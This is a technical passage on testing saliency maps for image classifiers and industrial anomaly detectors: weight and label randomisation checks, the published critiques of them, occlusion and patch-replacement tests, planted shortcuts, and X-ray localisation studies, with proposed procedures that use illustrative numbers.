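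We should expect some similarity between the maps even from a good method. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that when a network trains on random labels, the main directions of variation in its weights align with those in the image data. Networks first trained on random labels also often learned a new task faster than networks that started from scratch. So the network trained on shuffled labels has still learned something about what the images look like. If it has learned filters for the same edges and textures as the properly trained network, maps that mainly reflect those filters will look alike. Of the two randomisation tests, only weight randomisation removes what the network learned about the images, which is a reason to run both when the budget allows.

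### Detectors trained on normal images only

Shuffling the labels changes nothing when every training image is labeled "normal". But the engineer can change which images count as normal, refit the detector, and check whether the map of the same test image changes accordingly. A search found no formal tests of this kind on anomaly detectors. The published cases are illustrations, and the procedures below are proposals that use invented numbers.

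Some one-class detectors do have labels that an engineer could shuffle. Liznerski and colleagues train on normal images together with stand-ins for anomalies, and the detector in *CutPaste* learns to tell normal images from damaged copies. The engineer would have to generate the damaged copies once and store them, because a network cannot memorise labels for images it sees only once. If the network has memorised the shuffled labels and detects defects no better than chance, the map fails the test if it still marks the scratch on a scratched part as before.

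Liznerski and colleagues come close to this kind of test in one figure. With photographs of aeroplanes as the normal class, they increased the number of stand-in anomalies from 2 to 2,048 and then to the full set, and each time made maps for the same images of a bird, a ship and a truck. The maps built into their own detector concentrated increasingly on the object. The gradient maps for the other one-class detector have blobs in the centre. It would count against these maps if the blobs hardly changed while detection improved, but Liznerski and colleagues did not measure the change. A central blob is also not necessarily wrong, because the objects in such photographs tend to be in the middle.

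### Refitting on another normal category

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on handwritten 1s and another on 3s, and made Grad-CAM-style maps of the other digits. With 1 as the normal digit, the map of a 7 marked the horizontal bar at its top, and the map of a 2 marked its base and rounded top, which are the parts that a 1 lacks. They report similar results for the autoencoder trained on 3s.

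This is the closest published case to a test on other normal data, but Liu and colleagues present the pictures as examples of localisation and do not measure how much a digit's map changes between the two models. They also differentiate an odd quantity, the sum of the entries in the image's code. The code should be near zero for a normal digit. A code of $(2,-2)$ is far from zero but sums to 0, so the sum can miss an anomaly that a squared distance would catch.

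For industrial parts, switching between very different products is a poor test. Every part of a metal nut differs from a screw, so almost any map of the nut from a detector fitted to screws could be right. Two versions of one product work better. Suppose a factory makes a cover plate with an engraved logo and another without, and photographs both in the same way. The engineer fits one detector to each version, then uses both detectors to map the same scratched plate, which has a logo.

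| Place on the plate | Detector fitted to plates with a logo | Detector fitted to plain plates |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | Bright | Bright |
| Logo | Dark | Bright |

The scratch is anomalous for both detectors, so it serves as a reference for brightness. If the plain-plate detector does give plates with a logo a higher score, the map fails when the logo's brightness relative to the scratch is the same in both columns. A map that mostly redraws edges would fail, because the logo has the same edges for both detectors.

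### Mixing defects into the normal data

The engineer can also add scratched parts to the training images, so that the detector learns to treat scratches as normal. The scratch should then fade from the map of a different scratched part. Das and Bhuyan also trained on contaminated data, but to see how well detection held up.

How much the scratch should fade depends on the detector. Suppose one feature responds to scratches. On normal images it has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and on scratched images it has a mean of 0.50 and the same standard deviation. The engineer replaces a tenth of the training images with scratched ones, which raises the mean to 0.14 and the standard deviation to 0.12. The table gives the score of a new image with a feature value of 0.50.

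| Score | Normal images only | One tenth scratched |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 400 | 8.8 |
| Squared distance to the nearest stored feature | about 0.12 | almost 0 |

The plain distance falls by only a fifth, so a map of it that still marks the scratch is correct. Under the other two scores, the scratch is now almost normal, so a map of either score has failed if it shows the scratch as brightly as before on a fixed colour scale.

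A map that is unchanged after refitting is harder to interpret when the detector's structure determines what it responds to. Kauffmann and colleagues gave their autoencoder outlines of handwritten digits, in which the inside of each stroke had turned from white to black. The map marked only the contours. If the detector's structure explains this, as they argue, an autoencoder refitted to other digits might still reconstruct contours badly, and a faithful map would mark them again. The engineer can check whether the reconstruction error itself has moved. If it has and the gradient map has not, the fault is probably in the map.

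### The warning about outliers

Adebayo and colleagues write in their abstract that methods which fail their tests are inadequate for tasks that depend on the data or the model, and their first example is "finding outliers in the data". They did not test an anomaly detector, so the warning rests on an argument rather than an experiment. Whether an image is an outlier depends on the images it is compared with, since a 7 is an anomaly among 1s but ordinary among other 7s. A map that does not change with the training data therefore cannot show what makes the image unusual.

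The argument holds for explaining an alarm but goes too far as a claim about locating defects. Guided backpropagation fails the weight-randomisation test, yet Salehi and colleagues' guided maps located real defects well. An operator still cannot learn from that why the detector raised the alarm.

Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and they allow one exception. They accept a map that ignores the weights and the training data where knowing the network's architecture is enough, because the map may still reflect that architecture. It is hard to think of an inspection task where knowing the architecture would be enough. If two detectors had the same architecture, but one was trained on plates with a logo and the other on plain plates, such a map would give the same explanation for their opposite judgements about the logo.

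## Deciding what a pass or a fail means

Guided backpropagation failed the weight-randomisation test, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Researchers have argued since 2018 about what such results prove. Both sides reject maps that ignore the network, but critics of the test argue that a map can stay similar after randomisation for other reasons, such as the similarity measure, the choice of images, or unchanged parts of the network.

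### Signs and shared zeros

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replied to an early workshop version of the work by Adebayo and colleagues. It used MNIST digits to re-examine integrated gradients, one of the methods that had seemed to fail. Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent that method.

With the usual black starting image, integrated gradients gives black pixels a value of zero, as gradient times input does. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and the zeros that two maps share there raise the rank correlation of their absolute values. In a simulation with two lists of 784 random positive numbers, the correlation was above 0.8 once half the positions were zero in both. Sundararajan and Taly then compared the maps of trained and randomised networks in three ways, averaging over 50 digits.

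| Values | Pixels compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | nearly 1 |
| Absolute | Only those not black | about 0.4 |
| Signed | All | about 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.4 does not show that the map ignores the weights. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave absolute products with an average correlation of 0.424, because bright pixels tend to get large products with both lists and faint pixels small ones. For this method and these images, 0.42 is therefore the lowest value to expect. An engineer can calculate the lowest value for product photographs in the same way.

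The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, published later in 2018, also reported signed correlations and found the same split. The failure still applies to an operator who sees only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative values in separate colours, and they agree that nobody has properly studied how viewers read such pictures. They do not claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy, and their argument offers little defence of guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input.

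*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of that multiplication on an Inception network. Without it, the SSIM between original and randomised maps was almost half as high. The paper also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. BERT's maps changed under randomisation with or without the multiplication, probably because the program adds up many positive and negative values for each word.

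They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. That comparison is shaky, because their main results use SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The rank correlations in their appendix fall to about zero for both. The more useful finding is that for the same image maps, with the multiplication included, SSIM stayed fairly high while the rank correlation dropped to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

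Newer papers show similar disagreements between measures. In *qZACH-ViT*, the built-in map behaved like the Grad-CAM variant, with a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a negative rank correlation after randomisation. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore often decide whether the method passes or fails.

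### Images with one object in the middle

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld object to the test images. As in the shuffled-label test, a map that marks the strokes of a digit may be correct for both networks, even if one has random weights. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet photographs of a single centred object.

In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose to compare maps over several tasks $t$ from which the image $x$ could have come:

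$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, $S(x;M')$ is the map from a random network, and the last factor is the probability that $x$ came from task $t$. With a single ordinary task, this is essentially the original test.

They then built tasks in which only part of the image matters. For the half-digit task, they erased the bottom half of about half the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. On a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on their images of a digit with an added shape, where both networks reached 99% accuracy.

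Each image in the paired-image task combined two small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes, such as an espresso, and one from another group, such as a baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, guided maps from the fine-tuned network marked only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the pretrained network before fine-tuning marked both photographs. Plain gradients also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer them.

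These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They are weaker evidence that it will in practice, since Yona and Greenfeld judged a small number of maps by eye. Their formula also makes passing easy, because a difference on one artificial task can make the sum nonzero even if the map never changes on the task the user cares about. Yona and Greenfeld accept that the difference for guided backpropagation is close to zero on ordinary MNIST.

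The paired-image result is also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which a guided map shows which patterns the convolutional layers let through. Fine-tuning can teach those layers to filter out baboons. Many anomaly detectors keep the pretrained network frozen, so its layers never learn to filter out the normal features of a product. These detectors are probably more comparable to the pretrained ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, whose guided maps marked both photographs.

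### Whether small defects avoid the problem

No published experiment seems to test the single-object objection on defects, so the following argument is an inference. Suppose a metal plate has engraved letters, drilled holes and a small scratch. If the detector has learned that letters and holes are normal, a correct map marks only the scratch. A random network has not learned to distinguish the scratch from the other edges, so its map should differ from the detector's. If both maps show every edge, they cannot both be correct. A failure on such a plate is therefore stronger evidence against the map than a failure on MNIST.

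This advantage disappears when the defect is the only structure in the picture. A scratch on smooth plastic is like a digit on a black background, and the explanation of a network with random weights may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

The result in this case also depends on the similarity measure. Suppose the scratch covers a share $q$ of the pixels, and both maps rank it above everything else but their rankings are otherwise unrelated. Their rank correlation is then $3q(1-q)$. If the scratch covers 1% of the image, the correlation is only 0.03, which looks like a clear pass, but the brightest 1% of pixels overlap completely, which looks like a clear fail. Neither result is much evidence about the mapping method, because the scratch is the right place to mark in both networks.

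The objection is weaker for small defects on products with plenty of normal detail, but it still applies to defects on plain surfaces. An engineer can allow for this by running the test on images where a defect appears beside normal edges of similar contrast, and by reporting results for plain surfaces separately.

### Failing the test but winning under occlusion

Binder, Weber and colleagues raise a different kind of objection in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the weight test with an occlusion test, which replaced the regions a map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's output fell. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and 1,000 ImageNet images. On the weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but it did substantially better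 than them under occlusion. Several LRP variants also beat those three methods under occlusion.

If the occlusion results are right, a map that hardly changes when the weights change can still be better at finding the regions the output depends on. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is also imperfect, because partly blurred photographs are unlike the training images, and replacing regions with something other than blur could give a different result.

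Blurring may also favour guided backpropagation because it removes the edges and fine texture that guided maps mostly mark. Blurring the sharpest parts of a photograph would probably disturb any classifier, so a plain edge detector might do well on this test, but the comparison does not include one. The EfficientNet result is also hard to interpret because EfficientNet-B0, the feature extractor in EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so it is unclear what the guided rule changed there.

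Binder and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the two tests disagree. One is about how the randomisation test measures similarity, and the other is about what randomisation leaves unchanged.

### Why noise gets the best score

SSIM contains the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ of the two maps $A$ and $B$. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The minimum is then no higher than

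$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

For maps with values between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If each map has a variance of 0.04, the bound is about 0.011. Two maps of pure noise meet this condition and get a nearly perfect score, although they contain no information about either network. The supplement proves similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference.

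Noise can even turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a method draws the photograph's edges whatever the weights, then adds fresh noise with nine times the variance of the drawing. Two maps of the same image then have a correlation of $1/(1+9)=0.1$, which looks like strong dependence on the weights even though the method ignores them. Blurring both maps before comparing them would reveal the shared drawing.

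Plain gradients are grainy, which probably explains some of their low similarity. The grain is part of the exact derivative, not a measurement error, and it depends on the weights. But it gives little information about which region matters, so low similarity should not raise a method's rank. The published conference version adds that tuning a mapping method to do well on this test may lead to choosing a noisier method.

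Binder and colleagues also recommend dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared value instead of its maximum, because a single extreme pixel can determine the maximum. The choice of divisor affects SSIM but not rank correlation.

### Strong activations that survive randomisation

The usual cascade randomises the output layer first, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above cannot either, and a faithful map stays dark there before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 with five seeds, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left grass and water mostly dark.

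A second theorem concerns the places where the lower layers respond strongly. Take a single unit that receives $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, where every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. Replace the unit's weights with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total is larger is at most

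$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}.$$

This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution. For groups of equal size and a tenfold difference in strength, the probability is 3.2%, so the weak activations seldom dominate under random weights.

The size of the groups matters for small defects. Suppose a scratch strongly activates one cell of an 8-by-8 feature map and the other 63 cells are ten times weaker. Then $\gamma=\sqrt{63}$, and the probability that the weak cells contribute more in total rises to 21%. But a map's brightness depends more on the contribution per cell. For averages, $\gamma=\sqrt{1/63}$, and the probability falls to 0.4%. So if the pretrained layers respond strongly to the scratch, even a faithful map may keep marking it after the layers above become random.

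The theorem covers only a single unit, and it extends from activations to map values only if larger contributions get larger values. Binder and colleagues prove this condition for gradient times input, for one LRP rule and for Shapley values, which divide the output among the inputs by averaging over all combinations of them. They do not prove it for plain gradients or guided backpropagation.

The argument also depends on trained layers remaining below the random ones, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation still produced maps of bones when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight in their X-ray network. The theory of Nie and colleagues does explain this. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from partly randomised networks more than the evidence from fully randomised ones.

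Skip connections can keep the output stable in classifiers as well as in autoencoders. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end and found that the outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Locally, such a network behaves like

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights and $B$ passes through the skip connection. An LRP map of $B$ alone stayed practically the same, as it should. A method could change more only by misrepresenting $B$.

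*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and gradient histograms instead of SSIM, because Binder and colleagues showed that activation strengths persist after randomisation. But the persisting activations also affect the two replacements, and the noise result applies to rank correlation too. The paper also compares maps after randomising all convolutional and linear layers, which helps more because fewer trained parts remain.

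### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented two modified tests in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

For the smooth version, the program adds noise to 50 copies of an image, computes a map of each copy with the trained network and averages the maps. It does the same with the randomised network and compares the two averages. Using more than 50 copies changed the results little.

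**Efficient version.** The program computes only two maps per image, one with the trained weights and one with every layer random. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy, $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. With $e$ for the original map and $\hat e$ for the random one, the score is

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A random network should give a more disordered map. If 90% of the original map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 3.3. An unchanged map scores zero, and pure noise scores about zero because it is equally disordered before and after randomisation. Noise therefore no longer gets the best result automatically.

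Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small CNN with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On the ImageNet networks, smoothing considerably raised the SSIM of plain gradients and SmoothGrad but hardly changed that of guided backpropagation, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to account for only about a tenth of the gap at this level of smoothing.

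The efficient version changed the ranking more. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. No method was best across all the networks and datasets. Random maps generally ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP.

To check the tests, Hedström and colleagues made slight and severe changes to the inputs and the weights, and measured how consistently each test responded. A perfect test would score 1. One of the new versions came first in all 16 comparisons, but the averages were close, at 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. Many of the individual differences were within the variation between runs.

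The efficient version can miss changes that matter for inspection, because entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. Suppose randomising a student network moves the brightest area from a scratch to a logo of the same size, while the set of map values stays the same. The map has changed as it should, but the score is zero.

Hedström and colleagues also reversed the cascade, starting at the input. In both directions, ImageNet accuracy fell to chance after the first step, but the maps changed faster when the lowest layers were randomized first, which made guided backpropagation appear more sensitive to the weights. Starting at the input makes sense for a classifier trained as a whole, but it would be misleading for a detector with a frozen pretrained network. The lowest layers of that network contain no information about normal products, so a map that depended only on the pretrained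 features could pass easily.

### What the critics accept

Adebayo and colleagues use the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ to illustrate the basic requirement that an explanation should depend on the network. Its gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so different weights give a different map. Both Binder and colleagues and Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept this requirement, but they dispute the experiments and the conclusions people draw from them.

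Passing a randomisation test does not show that an explanation is correct, though. A faulty program that returned $(w_2,w_1)$ would also pass, because its output would respond to every change in the weights, but it would give each pixel the other's importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, therefore calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

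Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. That is the most defensible use of the test, but the result depends on how much change counts as an effect. Hedström and colleagues say that all the methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, pass because every map changed to some degree. Yona and Greenfeld worry that a test so easy to pass cannot separate useful methods from useless ones.

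A threshold set in advance makes the yes-or-no test stricter, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows why one is necessary. It runs the test as a complementary check, randomising the last three dense layers of a VGG-16. For plain gradients, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.42, the SSIM was 0.35 and the correlation of gradient histograms was 0.19. Without baselines for comparison, we can't tell whether a rank correlation of 0.42 is a pass.

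### Reading a result

For an anomaly detector, a reasonable criterion for a pass is that the similarity falls close to the baseline for different products. A fail means it stays near the baseline for two working detectors. The result is inconclusive if the similarity lies in between, if the two baselines are close together, or if the anomaly scores hardly changed.

A fail is stronger evidence when the whole network is random than when only the top layers are. Before accepting a pass, the engineer should blur both maps and compare them again to check whether grain caused the difference.

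In the table below, good localisation means that the map finds marked defects clearly better than an edge detector with the same blur.

| Weight test | Localisation | Most likely reading | What to do with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Good | The map depends on the detector and tends to mark defects. It may still miss the actual cause of a particular alarm. | Show it to operators, after checking on some images that changing the marked region lowers the score. |
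| Pass | Poor | Either the detector reacts to something other than the defect, such as lighting, or the map is mostly noise. | Keep it for investigating the detector. Change the marked regions and see whether the score responds. |
| Fail | Good | The defects stand out because of the image, the architecture or the pretrained features. | Use it at most to point to possible defects, and don't present it as the reason for the alarm. |
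| Fail | Poor | The map mostly shows the product's structure or an artefact of the method. | Check the code for errors, then choose another method. |

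## Testing the map by changing the input and by planting known faults

A map can pass every randomisation test and still mark the wrong place, as would happen with the faulty program that swapped two pixels' gradients. An engineer can catch such errors by changing the marked region and scoring the image again to see whether the score depends on that region. The engineer can also build a detector with a deliberate fault and check whether the map reveals it.

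### Replacing the marked region

In an occlusion test, covering the highest-ranked regions should lower the anomaly score, but only if the detector scores the replacement as normal. The procedure below is a proposal with invented numbers.

1. Run the complete detector on the flagged image and save its score.
2. Divide the image into equal patches, for example in a 16-by-16 grid, and rank them by their average map value.
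3. Replace the highest-ranked patch with the same patch from a normal image and score the result. Continue with the top two, four and eight patches.
4. Replace the same numbers of randomly chosen patches in the same way, with about 100 random choices for each number.
5. For each number of patches $k$, subtract the score after replacing the top patches from the average score after replacing random ones:

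$$G_k=\bar s_k^{\,\text{random}}-s_k^{\,\text{top}}.$$

A positive $G_k$ means the patches highlighted by the map matter more than average. If only two of the 100 random selections lower the score as much as the highlighted patches do, luck is an unlikely explanation. The random patches should lie on the product, because the patches highlighted by almost any map can lower the score more than patches of empty background. A stricter comparison uses the patches with the strongest edges, which a map that merely redraws the image would also highlight.

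For aligned products, the replacement can come from the normal image most similar to the flagged one. For textures such as leather, a normal patch of similar brightness will do. An autoencoder's own reconstruction is a poor source, because pasting it in automatically removes most of the error there. The engineer should also paste replacement patches into normal images. If the scores of those images rise noticeably, the detector is reacting to the seams, and blending the borders may help.

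### Why grey and blurred patches mislead

People often test classifiers by covering image regions with grey squares or blurred copies. An anomaly detector's training images may not include a grey square on a metal plate, so the detector can score the square as more anomalous than the defect it hides.

Suppose a detector divides a plate into 16 patches and measures the brightness and texture of each. Normal brightness is 0.70 and normal texture is 0.40, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. To score a patch, the detector calculates how many standard deviations its brightness and texture are from normal, squares the two numbers, and adds them.

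| Patch | Brightness | Texture | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.50 | 0.60 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| Flat grey | 0.50 | 0 | 16 + 64 = 80 |
| Blurred copy of the scratch | 0.50 | 0.10 | 16 + 36 = 52 |
| Sound metal | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Blurred copy of sound metal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1 + 36 = 37 |

The plate has one scratched patch and 15 sound ones. The next table shows the anomaly score after replacing either the scratched patch or a sound one chosen at random, for a detector that adds up the patch scores and for one that takes the highest.

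| Replacement | Sum, scratch replaced | Sum, sound patch replaced | Highest, scratch replaced | Highest, sound patch replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 32 | 32 |
| Normal patch | 16 | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Flat grey | 95 | 126 | 80 | 80 |
| Blurred copy | 67 | 83 | 52 | 37 |

Only the normal patch lowers the score. If the score is the sum of the patch scores, the grey test still works when compared with random patches, because grey adds 80 wherever it is placed and the difference of 31 remains. If the score is the highest patch score, the grey square becomes the most anomalous patch and the difference disappears. Blur does even worse with the highest patch score, raising it more when it covers the scratch than when it covers sound metal, so a correct map would fail the test.

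Blurring a region can also lower the anomaly score when the region has no fault. The pixel-distance detector of Kauffmann and colleagues gave every image a lower score after smoother resizing removed the finest detail. With such a detector, a blur test can make a map that marks fine detail look more accurate than it is.

### Whether the alarm goes away

Beating random patches does not show that the marked region caused the alarm. In the earlier example with the ageing lamp, the gradient map marked the scratch perfectly. Replacing the scratch with normal content lowers the score from 238 to 163, a fall of 75, while replacing 300 random pixels would lower it by only about 0.75. The map therefore does very well in the comparison, but the alarm stays on because the score is still above the threshold of 150. The engineer should always report both how far the score falls and whether it crosses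 the threshold.

If the detector uses the highest patch score as the image score, a second defect may also keep the alarm on. Suppose two scratches have patch scores of 32 and 30. Replacing the first lowers the image score by only 2, but replacing both removes the alarm. The procedure therefore keeps adding patches to the set it replaces.

The reverse test pastes the marked region into a normal image. If this raises an alarm, the region can cause one without the rest of the flagged image. A scratch might pass this test while the lamp is good, or fail it because the detector responds only to several faint deviations together.

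Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, describe changing the input as the dominant way to evaluate maps, but they cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which such tests ranked mapping methods inconsistently. On ImageNet, for example, the good result for guided backpropagation may be partly due to the blur. The test is more useful for checking the map for a single alarm than for choosing the best method in general.

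### Planting a background that gives the answer away

We rarely know which features a real network relies on. Adebayo and colleagues got around this in 2020 by training a CNN on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but is unrelated to the task. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained the network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned the shortcut, they showed it the backgrounds alone, and it labelled 97% of them correctly.

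In this test, a faithful map should mark the background. Maps of 190 images were compared with two masks using the structural similarity index (SSIM). The strict mask marks the background evenly and leaves out the animal. The relaxed mask weights the background by the map that the same explanation method produces for an empty background.

| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
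| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.075 | 0.98 |

They conclude that the maps can reveal this fault. The relaxed mask supports this only weakly, because it largely compares a method with itself. A method that redraws the image would draw the same bamboo with and without a dog, and would score well whatever the network had learned. VarGrad ranks first with one mask and close to last with the other. The experiment needs a second network that does not use the background, to see whether its maps look different.

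Adebayo and colleagues also gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label. The maps of those images hardly differed from maps by a network trained on the right labels, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. A map is therefore not a reliable way to find a mislabelled training image.

### Planting a tag, stripes or blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. For instance, every hand X-ray labelled as pre-pubertal got a hospital tag.

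They measured how much a network relied on the signal by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. The table shows SSIM for the tag in the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Desired result |
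|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | High |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.61 | Low |
| Faulty against normal network's map, image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | Low |

Guided backpropagation marked the tag best when the network relied on it, but it also marked the tag when the network did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn that the method is more prone to false alarms, which is a fair warning for a user who sees only one map. However, the difference between the faulty and normal networks is larger for guided backpropagation (0.20) than for plain gradients (0.09). This also holds for the knees and the dogs. For the dogs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use it. Guided maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but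 a user could extract it only by comparing them with maps from a normal network.

The last row concerns a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. The two guided maps are so similar that this user would have no reason to be suspicious. The lower value for plain gradients is not clearly better, because their maps are grainy and would probably differ between two normal networks as well. All the methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the test image contained it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, proposing another measure for unknown shortcuts and arguing that some explanations may reveal them. Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM.

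### What people do with the maps

Both studies also asked people to judge the networks. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With plain gradients, the median rating fell from 4 for a sound classifier to 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers. Participants firmly rejected classifiers with random top layers or mislabelled training data, but they mostly cited the wrong predictions as the reason and seldom the maps.

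The 2022 study had 200 participants and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave faulty classifiers a median rating of 3, with or without the warning, and people who saw no explanation gave them a median of 4. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as "tag", affects the output.

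These participants could check the predictions themselves by looking at the dog photographs. A factory operator usually has less information to judge by, and may be looking at the map because the defect is hard to see. The operator could therefore rely on the map more, including when it is wrong.

### Planting a fault in an anomaly detector

A detector trained only on normal images has no classes that a tag could correlate with, so the engineer has to plant the fault by altering the normal training data. Stickers and lighting are easy to control. The following cases are proposals.

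| Normal training images | Test image | What a faithful map should mark |
|---|---|---|
| No stickers | Sound part with a sticker | The sticker |
| A sticker in the same corner of every image | Sound part without a sticker | The empty corner |
| A sticker on half the images | Scratched part with a sticker | The scratch, but not the sticker |
| Good lighting | Sound part, slightly darker throughout | The whole part, faintly |

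Before looking at any map, the engineer has to confirm that the fault works. The measure used for classifiers carries over if an alarm takes the place of the class:

$$P\big(s(x')>t\;\big|\;s(x)\le t\big),$$

where $x$ is a sound image that fits the training data, $x'$ is the same image with the artefact added or removed, and $t$ is the alarm threshold. The result should be high for the first, second and fourth cases, and low for the sticker in the third. The limits of 85% and 10% are a reasonable start. If the sticker hardly affects the score, a map that leaves it dark is correct.

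The empty corner is the hardest case for Grad-CAM, which can mark only places where some channel is active. The third case reveals whether a map marks every edge. The fourth tests whether a map can show a cause that has no particular location, though dividing every map by its own maximum may still produce a bright spot. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted shortcut to check its own faithfulness tests, by seeing whether they pick the mapping method that best reveals the shortcut. An engineer could check an occlusion test the same way.

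### Collapsed lungs and pneumonia

Planted tags are easier to find than most real abnormalities. Two studies of chest X-rays provide better evidence on real ones, although they tested classifiers trained on labelled abnormalities, not anomaly detectors.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used eight methods to make saliency maps for an Inception v3 classifier. The data were 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), with outlines of the affected area, and 14,863 for pneumonia, with boxes. The paper scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. It also scored a fixed image, the average of all the training and validation masks, which does not depend on the X-ray.

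| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method, smoothed integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions, was the only method to beat the average mask. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did no better than the average mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. Tests on aligned products should include this baseline, because defects are often more common in certain places, such as a rim or a joint.

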